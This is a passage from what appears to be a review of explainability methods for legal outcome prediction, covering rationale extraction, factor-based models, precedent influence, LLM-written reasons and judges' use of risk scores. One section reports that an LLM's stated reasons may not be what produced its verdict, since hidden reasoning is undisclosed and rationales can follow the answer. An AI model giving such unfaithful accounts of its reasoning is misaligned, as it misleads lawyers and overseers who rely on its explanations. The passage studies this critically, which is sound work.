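
A good rationale has high figures in the first three columns and a low one in the last. MaRC was clearly the most faithful by the two normalised measures, but part of its lead comes from searching for a mask that does well on almost exactly these measures. Attention and integrated gradients were no better than random on comprehensiveness.

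For the expert test, the researchers took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under each article. Expert A, a lawyer who knew the article and the result, read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported finding a violation. Expert B, a second lawyer, then saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR and Expert A, and judged whether each set, taken together, supported a finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

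MaRC's rationales failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine. ISR chose 25 fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about the ownership of a Moscow flat and an eviction. Here are five of them:

- *moscow . the first applicant*
- *. f . sold the*
- *. m . died . the first*
- *family . 12 . on 15*
- *cassation appeal . c . eviction proceedings 16 .*

Expert B called MaRC's selections "random words". Expert A mostly marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events. Over the ten cases, Expert A's selections totaled 3,959 tokens and MaRC's 5,183, but Expert B found Expert A's far more sufficient.

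Fourteen of the 25 fragments seem to contain a paragraph number, between 4 and 19. The classifier may depend on these numbers, as an earlier LEGAL-BERT model did, even though its dataset leaves out the inadmissible cases that made them informative for that model. Or ISR may have extracted the wrong fragments, since its sufficiency was hardly better than random. The expert test can't separate problems in the model from problems in the extraction method.

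Some of the failures also come from how the programs cut the text. Five or ten tokens starting mid-sentence will look absurd even if they contain an important fact. The passages might have passed more often if the programs had extended them to full sentences. MaRC's longer passages were sometimes readable. For example, in *Vassallo v. Hungary*, about a father trying to get his children returned to Spain, MaRC kept the opening sentence, on the authorities' alleged failure to examine the matter swiftly.

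The sample is very small. With seven failures in ten cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the difference between MaRC and ISR could easily be chance. All ten cases were violations, and one person judged them. Expert B could also probably tell which passages a human had chosen, because the programs' text had lost its capital letters. The researchers say they could not run a larger test because expert time cost thousands of euros.

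### Automatic measures and automatic graders

The best method differs across the automatic measures in the table. MaRC leads on the first two, attention on the third and LIME on the last. One reason is that the first two measures use the model's confidence, while the others count correct predictions, and that count changes only when a prediction switches sides.

Namazov and colleagues also tried ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that deletes the same share of top-ranked words from every text, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures how far performance drops. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar gaps, and deleting equal shares controls for length. Attention did best on this test, and ISR beat MaRC. But because ROAR retrains the model, it can't show whether the original model used the deleted words.

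To see whether LLMs could replace the expensive expert, the researchers asked three open-weight models the same questions about the 30 sets of passages. They measured agreement with Expert B by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement:

| Grader, without examples | Sufficient? | Supportive? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.03 |
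| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | −0.23 |

Even Llama's 0.40 has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the models some of Expert B's earlier answers raised Gemma's agreement on sufficiency to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a supplier who uses an LLM to certify its highlights would have to show that the LLM agrees with lawyers. *Vichara* (2026) found a similar gap in India, where Qwen2.5-7B's written explanations scored higher on automatic metrics but three practising advocates preferred GPT-4o-mini's.

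### Highlighting whole paragraphs

Selecting whole paragraphs avoids broken fragments of text. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that first selects paragraphs and then predicts from them. It scores each paragraph of the facts between 0 and 1 and drops those scoring 0.5 or less. Training penalties encourage it to keep about 30% of the paragraphs and to choose ones that lead to better predictions than a random selection.

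The task was to predict which articles the applicant had complained about, not which ones the Court found violated. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* compares this to recognising the topic of a text, which is easier than predicting who wins. The best version had a sufficiency of 0.040 and a comprehensiveness of 0.204. Its F1 was 72.8 on the full text, 70.5 on the selected paragraphs and 55.9 on the rest, so the selected paragraphs were nearly enough, but the others contained much of the same information. The design also isn't completely faithful, because the network mixes information between paragraphs before it discards any, so a paragraph it keeps can contain information from one it drops.

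An expert in the Court's case law had marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. Of the model's top choices, 53.6% matched the expert's, compared with 35.1% for random selection. Training the model to choose the paragraphs that the Court cited in its reasons did not improve the match, which was 51.4%, and both faithfulness measures were slightly worse. In the mismatches, the model treated any mention of health problems or medical examinations as a sign of a complaint about torture or ill-treatment, and mentions of appeals to higher courts as a sign of a complaint about detention.

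For predicting outcomes, the match is much worse. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether each article was violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed. They compared integrated gradients with a contrastive method, which is designed to find what separates the predicted outcome from one alternative. Both methods' scores barely correlated with the paragraphs the Court cited, with coefficients between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match.

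In one child-custody case, the model correctly predicted no violation of the right to a fair trial. The contrastive method's top paragraph fitted that prediction because it said a court had dismissed the father's request after he failed to submit the required documents. Its second-ranked paragraph favoured the father, describing how M.E., who was supposed to bring the child to meetings, refused to cooperate. The top paragraph from integrated gradients also favoured him, describing how pleased the child had been to see her father. All three paragraphs are about the dispute, but a lawyer couldn't use them together to explain the prediction.

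Staliūnaitė and colleagues removed information about legal concepts from the model's internal numbers until a simple classifier could no longer detect it. Outcome predictions didn't get significantly worse, which they took as evidence that the model doesn't rely on legal reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because F1 dropped by as much as 0.26, and in a small test set even a drop that large may not reach significance.

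### Lawyers disagree about which facts matter

Most of these comparisons use one expert's marks, or the Court's citations, as the right answer. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, measured how far two experts in human rights law agreed. Both read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases, averaging 2,764 words per case. For each article the applicant relied on, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 pairs of highlights.

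The average kappa was only 0.24, and individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. By comparison, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for people marking evidence in non-legal tasks, such as checking a claim against a source.

Much of the experts' disagreement seems to come from not knowing exactly what the applicant had complained about. Article 6 covers many separate rights, including a hearing within a reasonable time, and the experts were told only "Article 6". Their average kappa was 0.15 on that article and 0.26 on the others. It was 0.09 for secondary complaints that the Court's database leaves out, compared with 0.28 for the rest. They also agreed less on longer texts. Better instructions would probably help, but the Convention's abstract wording also leaves room for real differences of opinion.

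Xu and colleagues then compared the experts with six BERT-type models, using integrated gradients to find the words each model relied on. The kappas between models and experts were all between 0.09 and 0.12. Giving the models the text of the article raised their macro-F1 from about 75 to 81 but hardly changed their agreement with the experts. The two lawyers reached a kappa of only 0.24 with each other, so a model shouldn't be expected to match either of them perfectly, but the models still fell well short of that level.

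### Why a convincing highlight can be worse

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reason. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In the invented example, the prediction rests on an irrelevant phrase, "represented by a lawyer in the capital". A lawyer who sees that phrase highlighted will rightly distrust the prediction, but will probably accept it if the judge's ruling is highlighted instead.

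Suppliers have a commercial reason to prefer the second kind of highlight. They can extend fragments to full sentences, filter out dates and names, or train the highlighter on passages that lawyers have marked. Extending fragments makes a rationale easier to read and conceals nothing if the original fragment remains visible. Filtering out dates and names is riskier, because a highlighted date may be the only sign that the model depends on dates. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is right.

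A highlighted passage that seems irrelevant doesn't prove that the model is bad. The extraction method may have failed, as it may have in *Malayevy*, or another lawyer might have found the passage relevant. A lawyer can check whether the passage affected the prediction by deleting it, running the model again and comparing the change with the change from deleting another passage of similar length. With an LLM, the lawyer should repeat each run several times, because the answer may change even when the text stays the same. In the invented case, deleting the judge's ruling lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, while deleting the sentence about the applicant's lawyer lowers it to 0.60.

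## Explanations by legal factors, precedents and written reasons

Lawyers argue by naming the legally relevant facts, citing earlier cases and explaining how these lead to a result. Some systems explain their predictions in one of these ways, instead of only highlighting passages.

### Comparing cases by their factors

A factor is a legally meaningful fact pattern that favours one side. In 1987, Rissland and Ashley presented HYPO, a program that compared US trade-secret cases by such patterns. A later program, CATO, developed the method. People coded the facts of each case by hand.

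In trade secret cases, US courts consider how well the owner guarded the information, how many outsiders knew it, how much it cost to develop and how easily others could duplicate it. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) cites *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, where the court noted that information can be a trade secret even if competitors could easily duplicate it. In that case, the factor of the owner's security measures outweighed the factor of easy duplication.

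Suppose a company sues a competitor for copying its formula for a cleaning fluid. The company spent four years developing the formula and kept it in a safe. But a good chemist could work it out, and the company had shown it to two investors without a confidentiality agreement. The table compares this invented case with *Mason*, reduced to two factors, and with an invented precedent, Case B:

| Factor | Favours | New case | *Mason* | Case B |
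|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costly development | Owner | Yes | No | No |
| Easy to duplicate | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosed to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | | ? | For the owner | For the defendant |

A program in the style of HYPO or CATO builds an argument in three moves:

1. For the company, it cites *Mason*, which shares two factors with the new case.
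2. For the competitor, it distinguishes *Mason*, because this company also disclosed its formula to outsiders, and cites Case B.
3. For the company, it distinguishes Case B, because the owner there had spent little on development.

In later formal models, a precedent settles a new case when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. Case B doesn't settle this dispute, because the company's four years of work count in its favour. Without that work, Case B would settle it, since the competitor would have the same advantage as the defendant in Case B, plus the ease of duplication. Both lawyers can see that evidence about the development work might decide the case.

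They can also argue about whether a factor is present. In *Technicon Data Systems Corp. v. Curtis 1000*, the court held that a secret was not readily ascertainable, because more than 2,000 hours of work had not yielded a fully functional product.

### Extracting the factors from text

Coding cases by hand is too slow for a large archive. *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) describes a design in which a machine-learning model uses the text to predict which factors are present, and a separate, transparent step predicts the decision from those factors.

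His example is the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles disputes over internet domain names. A complainant must first show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark. Suppose a company called Acme complains about acme-is-awful.com:

1. Separate models, one for each of 46 factual features, read the text of the case. Here they might find that the domain name contains the whole trademark and adds a term of disparagement.
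2. These features support the legal point that the name is confusingly similar.
3. Rules combine this point with the others that Acme has to prove.

If the complaint fails on the first point, the system can list the features that would have supported it, and the complainant can check whether they forgot to mention one. This could help people without a lawyer, although Branting acknowledges that there is little research on what explanations they need.

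The second step gives a faithful explanation, because the decision depends only on the features it lists. But the models that find the features are ordinary text classifiers, which can rely on spurious cues. Their mistakes also accumulate. If a decision depends on three factors and the models get each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will get all three right in 73% of cases.

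Lawyers can define the features themselves, as they did for CATO. Annotators can instead mark the findings in a small sample of decisions and have a program look for similar sentences in the rest. This takes less work, but the decisions must include findings or reasoning.

### A model of the right to a fair trial

Collenette and colleagues built a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights from legal guides, without training it on past cases. It is a tree with the outcome at the top and the legal issues below. One issue is whether the trial was fair and public. For the answer to be yes, the trial must have:

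- taken a reasonable time
- had an independent and impartial tribunal
- taken place in public
- given both sides equal opportunities
- respected access to a court and legal certainty.

Each branch ends in a question for the user, such as whether the authorities prevented the defendant from seeing a lawyer. The program prints its conclusion at each branch, so a lawyer can trace how an answer leads to the result. When the law changes, a developer can edit the affected branch, whereas a trained classifier would need new cases decided under the new rule. Collenette and colleagues see a sign of this problem in JURI SAYS, the website that forecasts pending Strasbourg cases. Its overall accuracy had fallen to 59.1% by July 2022.

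The researchers tested their own model on 30 new cases, half of them violations. It got 29 right, or 97%, while the 2016 text classifier of Aletras and colleagues had an accuracy of 84% on 80 Article 6 cases. The researchers traced their model's one mistake, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single factor that they had wrongly marked as present. Tracing an error this way would be very hard with a neural network.

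The comparison with the text classifier is uneven because the researchers transcribed the factors by hand from judgments that also stated the result. In addition, the model outputs "no violation" by default. It got all 15 non-violations right because the transcribed factors did not lead to a finding of violation.

Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can authoritatively answer the program's questions, so the user has to supply part of the decision the program is supposed to predict. For example, a later version of the tree asks whether delays in the proceedings were justified, which may be the main thing the Court has to decide in a case about slow proceedings.

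Collenette and colleagues argue that answering the program's questions is no more work than writing the description of the facts that a text classifier reads. This is a good argument about effort, but it doesn't address who has the authority to decide the answers. Writing that a case took six years is different from deciding that the delay was justified. The argument works best if the user is a judge, who has to answer the questions anyway, but then the program serves as a checklist rather than a forecast. A lawyer could still run the program with each answer to a disputed question to see whether the outcome depends on it.

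The researchers then turned to the narrower question of whether the Court would find an application admissible. Many of the questions this involves are simpler to answer, such as whether the applicant is a person or a legal entity. If the user answers that the applicant is neither, the tool explains that the applicant cannot bring a case and recommends not applying. Fourteen lawyers surveyed after trying the web version were mostly positive about its explanations, though one wanted references to the key cases. The survey did not measure whether the recommendations were correct.

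### Can a model answer the questions itself?

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, tried to find the fair-trial factors automatically. They had 27 final-year law students read the Court's reasoning in 695 cases and mark the relevant issues and factors. The students' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.55 on violations and 0.57 on non-violations. This is well above the 0.24 agreement between the two experts who highlighted words in Strasbourg cases, but those experts did not see the Court's reasons.

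The researchers then trained BERT-type models to find the same issues and factors from the facts sections. The table gives the average F1 for identifying those that were relevant:

| Level of the tree | Trained models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 issues | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 18 intermediate factors | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 34 detailed factors | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The models clearly learned something, but these scores are too low for a reliable first stage. More fundamentally, the researchers merged "relevant and satisfied" with "relevant but not satisfied", so the models could flag that a case was about delay, but not whether the delay was justified, which Medvedeva and McBride say only a judge can settle. Current LLMs may be better at extracting factors, but a supplier would have to test them on both tasks, using documents from before the decision.

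### Tracing a prediction to earlier cases

Lawyers also argue from precedents. A trained classifier doesn't cite precedents, but its weights come from past cases, so researchers can examine which of those cases most affected a prediction. The obvious method is to retrain the model without one training case, see how its error on the new case changes, and repeat this for every training case. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) used over 8,000 training cases from Strasbourg, so this would have taken over 8,000 rounds of training.

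They used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving a training case $z$ slightly more weight on the model's error for a new case $z'$:

$$\text{influence}(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z$$

Here $\nabla \ell_z$ describes how the error on the training case changes as each model weight changes, and $\nabla \ell_{z'}$ does the same for the new case. $H$ describes how the slope of the overall training error changes as the weights change. A training case has a large influence if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that strongly affects the error on the new case.

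Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with two sets of precedents: the cases the Court cited, and all past cases in which applicants had relied on the same articles. A precedent counted as applied if its outcome matched that of the new case, and as distinguished if it differed. These are the correlations for a LEGAL-BERT model, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Type of precedent | Cited by the Court | All cases under the same articles |
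|---|---|---|
| Applied, earlier violation | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Applied, earlier non-violation | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, earlier violation | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, earlier non-violation | −0.002 | −0.023 |

The researchers conclude that the models use precedent differently from human judges. Better prediction did not bring closer agreement with the judges. Of the four models tested, the one with the highest F1 score (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest (0.64) had 0.137.

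The figures for cited cases look worse than they are. If a judgment cites three of 8,000 training cases, even a model that ranked those three as the most influential would have a correlation of only about 0.03, because the other 7,997 cases are all tied as "not cited". The 0.180, however, is weak evidence of legal reasoning, because a model could achieve it by recognising that two cases are about the same article. The difference between applied and distinguished precedents is also partly expected, since training on a violation tends to push predictions for similar cases towards "violation", whether or not the model has compared them as a lawyer would.

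Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, objects that the study used facts written after the decision and does not explain new predictions. The formula has the same limitation, because it measures the effect on the model's error, which is unknown until the court decides. For a pending case, the system would have to treat its own prediction as correct. When Valvoda and Cotterell selected precedents to match the models' own predictions, the correlations were at most 0.032.

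An influential training case is not a precedent in the legal sense. It may have affected the model's weights because of its layout or vocabulary, which would give a lawyer no legal grounds for citing it.

### Reasons written by a language model

LLMs can produce the most familiar kind of explanation, a written argument. Raina and colleagues, whose study of GPT-5.4 and freedom of expression supplied the case of the prisoner's printouts, examined the quality of these arguments. Under Article 10, the Court asks four questions:

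1. Did the authorities interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, and so proportionate to that aim?

The researchers tried three prompts. One only described the task and the format of the answer. Another set out the four steps, as a legal expert had written them. For the third, GPT-5.4 first worked out the steps from the Court's own guide to Article 10 and then followed them. Three senior law students compared the resulting assessments of 22 cases with the Court's reasoning and scored them out of 5:

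| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format only | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 0.82 |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 0.77 |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 0.77 |
| Always "violation" | – | – | – | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4 nearly always included all four steps, even without instructions to do so. It never cited a nonexistent paragraph, and it found over 80% of the paragraphs in its input that the Court relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, so it was less selective about which facts mattered.

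Raina and colleagues call the reasoning shallow, which seems harsh for average scores of around 4 out of 5. Their close reading of *Tergek v. Türkiye* supports the criticism better than the scores do. Given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference is a violation, so the assessment should have ended there, but the model continued to the next steps. It also relied on a Turkish judge's ruling for the prisoner, although the Constitutional Court had disagreed. On proportionality, it missed the burden on prison staff of checking so many printouts, the practical point that persuaded the European Court of Human Rights.

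GPT-5.4 made the mistake about lawfulness partly because it did not receive the parties' submissions, which showed that they agreed the interference had a legal basis. In other ways, the model had an advantage over a lawyer with a pending case. Its facts came from finished judgments, and the researchers gave it a list of the precedents the Court had cited. Roughly half of the cases could also have been in its training data.

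Predictions were not noticeably more accurate when the reasoning was better. Assessments with a correct prediction scored 4.27 for comprehensiveness and those with a wrong one scored 4.20, a correlation of 0.08. Only 60 assessments were scored, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The students also gave mostly high scores, and their agreement on which assessments deserved the higher ones was barely better than chance. The study therefore can't rule out a modest link, but a lawyer has no reason to treat a thorough assessment as a sign that the prediction is right.

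Using other LLMs to grade the reasoning didn't solve this problem. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with each other more than the students did, but their scores for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average scores, at 0.16 to 0.33. The students' inconsistency must explain part of this weak correlation.

### Did the written reasons produce the answer?

Even a sound argument may not be the reason for the model's answer. Before writing its assessment, GPT-5.4 generated hidden reasoning that averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens per case, depending on the prompt. The visible answers averaged 960 to 1,340 tokens. OpenAI doesn't disclose the hidden reasoning. It may return a short summary, but under the simplest prompt the summary was empty in half of the cases. Raina and colleagues therefore warn that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated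 reasons produced the decision. Disclosing the hidden text would help, but that text is also generated output and does not record the calculations that selected each word.

The order in which a model writes its verdict and reasons also matters. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a version of Llama 3 8B for Indian cases that is prompted to predict the outcome first and then write a rationale. Because an LLM generates text from left to right, reasons written after the verdict cannot have contributed to it. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, the model at least generates its verdict from text that includes them. But a model with hidden reasoning may already have reached an answer before it starts the visible text.

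There is also evidence that LLMs can justify either result. For example, the legal expert who read contradictory answers from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test found no unsound analysis in them. If a model can write a sound argument for either side, the argument doesn't explain why the model chose one. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4's conclusion on lawfulness should have settled the case but evidently did not.

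Common ways of grading explanations do not detect this problem. In 2024, Nigam and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate 25 explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo for clarity and for how well they supported the outcome. The best set-up averaged 3.73 and 4.27 out of 5. But a justification that a model generates only after predicting the outcome could score well on both. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* also measures how many words a generated explanation shares with a reference text. Medvedeva argues that such measures reward surface similarity and that the resulting explanations may be "persuasive but legally empty".

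A better test is to change a fact on which the written reasons depend. If, according to GPT-5.4's reasons, withholding 61 pages was proportionate because staff could not check so many, a lawyer could change the number to two and run the prompt again several times. If the verdict stays the same and only the stated reason changes, the number of pages was probably not decisive. The test is not conclusive, because a court can also have more than one sufficient reason for a decision. The lawyer could also change details that the reasons don't mention, such as a party's name. If the verdict then changes more often than it does between runs of the same prompt, the written reasons omit something that affected the verdict.

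### What a lawyer can check and contest

Suppose an applicant complains that a civil case took six years, and three systems all predict "no violation", each with a different kind of explanation:

| Explanation | What the lawyer can check | What happens if the lawyer corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor: the applicant caused the delay | The court file, to see who asked for adjournments | The lawyer changes the answer, and the rules show whether the result changes |
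| Precedent: an earlier case with a similar delay had a strong influence on the model | The earlier judgment, to see how the cases differ | Nothing, unless the developer retrains the model |
| Written reasons: the complexity of the case justified the delay | Each claim and citation, and whether the conclusion follows | The lawyer has to run the prompt again, and the model may reach the same result for a new reason |

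Legal factors give the lawyer the most control if the system has the right rules and a person can check how it identified the factors. Written reasons cover more of the case and may suggest arguments the lawyer had missed. Once checked, those arguments can be used even if they played no part in the prediction, but they are not evidence that the prediction is reliable.

Medvedeva and McBride consider explanations grounded in law desirable for lawyers, who can supply their own, but essential for people without a lawyer. They also want the explanations to concern future judgments and the soundness of the reasoning to be suitably tested. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three conditions. The GPT-5.4 study applied legal reasoning and had people assess it, but took its facts from judgments the Court had already written.

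## What judges do with a prediction

One argument for using imperfect predictions in court is that a judge still decides, and will notice when the prediction is wrong. Whether this works depends on two habits of the judge. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the tool is right, $r$ the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge corrects. With two possible outcomes, the judge and the tool together are right in this share of cases:

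$$ar + (1-a)c$$

They do better than the tool alone only if the judge corrects more wrong answers than they reject right ones:

$$(1-a)c > a(1-r)$$

If a tool is right 80% of the time and the judge corrects half of its mistakes, accuracy rises to 90%. If the judge also rejects one in eight of the tool's right answers, accuracy falls back to 80%.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts. They ask how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A score that predicts well may not predict better than judges, and one that does may not improve their decisions. In a 2018 study they describe, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions made by an algorithm instead of judges. In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to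 24.7%, or jailings by up to 41.9%. But when real judges received a score and could ignore it, the effects were modest at most.

Unlike the programs in the earlier sections, these scores are based on structured records, such as age, charges and past convictions, rather than case text. They also predict what a defendant will do, not what a court will decide. The studies can still show how judges respond to a machine's advice and whether they reject it in the right cases. The effects may differ in size for programs that predict court decisions, partly because a judge can check a prediction based on case text against the text itself.

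### Two randomised trials of bail advice

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It rates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime, and local rules turn the ratings into a recommendation on bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit money to go free. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. In every case, they also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

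Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial, about 40% of its cases. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The researchers knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge didn't, so the table can compare decisions with the advice in both halves of each trial:

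| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Required bail against the advice | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Released without bail against the advice | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Showing judges the score raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the Dane County judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but the judges agreed with it that often without seeing it. A supplier who advertises a high rate of agreement should also say how often judges would have agreed anyway.

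Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then missed court or offended. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But because the score was provided at random, the researchers could still estimate how much it changed the error rate, and they found no significant difference.

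Relying on the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did, and so would relying on Llama 3, which the researchers gave the same records. In Dane County, then, leaving the decision to judges protected defendants from a harsh tool, but the tool did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 58% without bail when they had no PSA and 45% when they had it. But the share of all cases that led to new criminal activity did not change significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without it). Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

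Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of an effect on crime. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail seems to have deterred only about 5% of those arrested. If bail deterred so few people, even a commissioner who made the best use of a perfect score could have had little effect on crime. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the commissioners used the advice.

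When the score recommended release without bail, the Utah judges still required bail in about 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the score and 72% if they had. They decided from paper files rather than at a hearing, which makes their task closer to reading a case file alongside a prediction.

Judging whether the shift towards release was an improvement requires weighing the harm of bail against the harm of crime. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of assumptions about these harms. The case for showing judges the score grew stronger as they assumed bail to be more harmful, but other assumptions could change the answer. A court has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can tell whether a tool works.

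### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias has led people in fields such as aviation to miss problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice. People can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice.

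There is some evidence that judges discount good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one was a poor predictor of misbehavior. Human oversight therefore improved on the algorithm's decisions or added new mistakes, depending on the judge.

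Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence shrank over time. These departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which may reflect bias. A rough simulation suggested that always following the score's advice to keep low-risk people out of prison would have led to fewer and shorter prison terms, but slightly more reoffending. Not every departure was a mistake, since a judge may also consider what punishment an offence deserves.

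There is less evidence of automation bias among judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and think this should ease fears about automation bias. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge could reject half of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones. To detect this, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the tool was wrong.

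The Dane County results for people with a score of 5 may be an example of following poor advice, since more of them had to pay bail and the trial found no overall benefit. But the trial can't show which recommendations were wrong. Judges may respond differently to a fluent argument from an LLM than to a number from 1 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

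### Experiments with LLM assistance

In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. If someone doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but only if the creditor's papers meet legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check the papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments and found that the court should have refused 4% of them outright.

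Researchers built an assistant that uses an LLM to check each requirement and cites the relevant quotes and tables in the court file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, for up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), also gives the accuracy of the assistant by itself, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

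| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% |
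| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 93% |

The students with the assistant matched or beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but by only about half a percentage point on average. Most of their improvement over the unaided students could therefore have come from simply accepting the assistant's answers.

Students with the assistant also made different kinds of mistakes, which overall accuracy does not show. On the last requirement, they caught 95% of the defects, compared with 58% for students without it, but they also rejected more valid requests. On the debtor's address, they caught 16 of the 24 defects, compared with 18 for the unaided students. This would be consistent with automation bias if the assistant had missed those defects, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

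The students were new to the work and had more time than court staff. A four-hour study also can't show whether people become careless after months of mostly good advice. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Pakistan, which enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive access and training in how to use it, 180 to receive access and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about 10 times for those given access and the general course.

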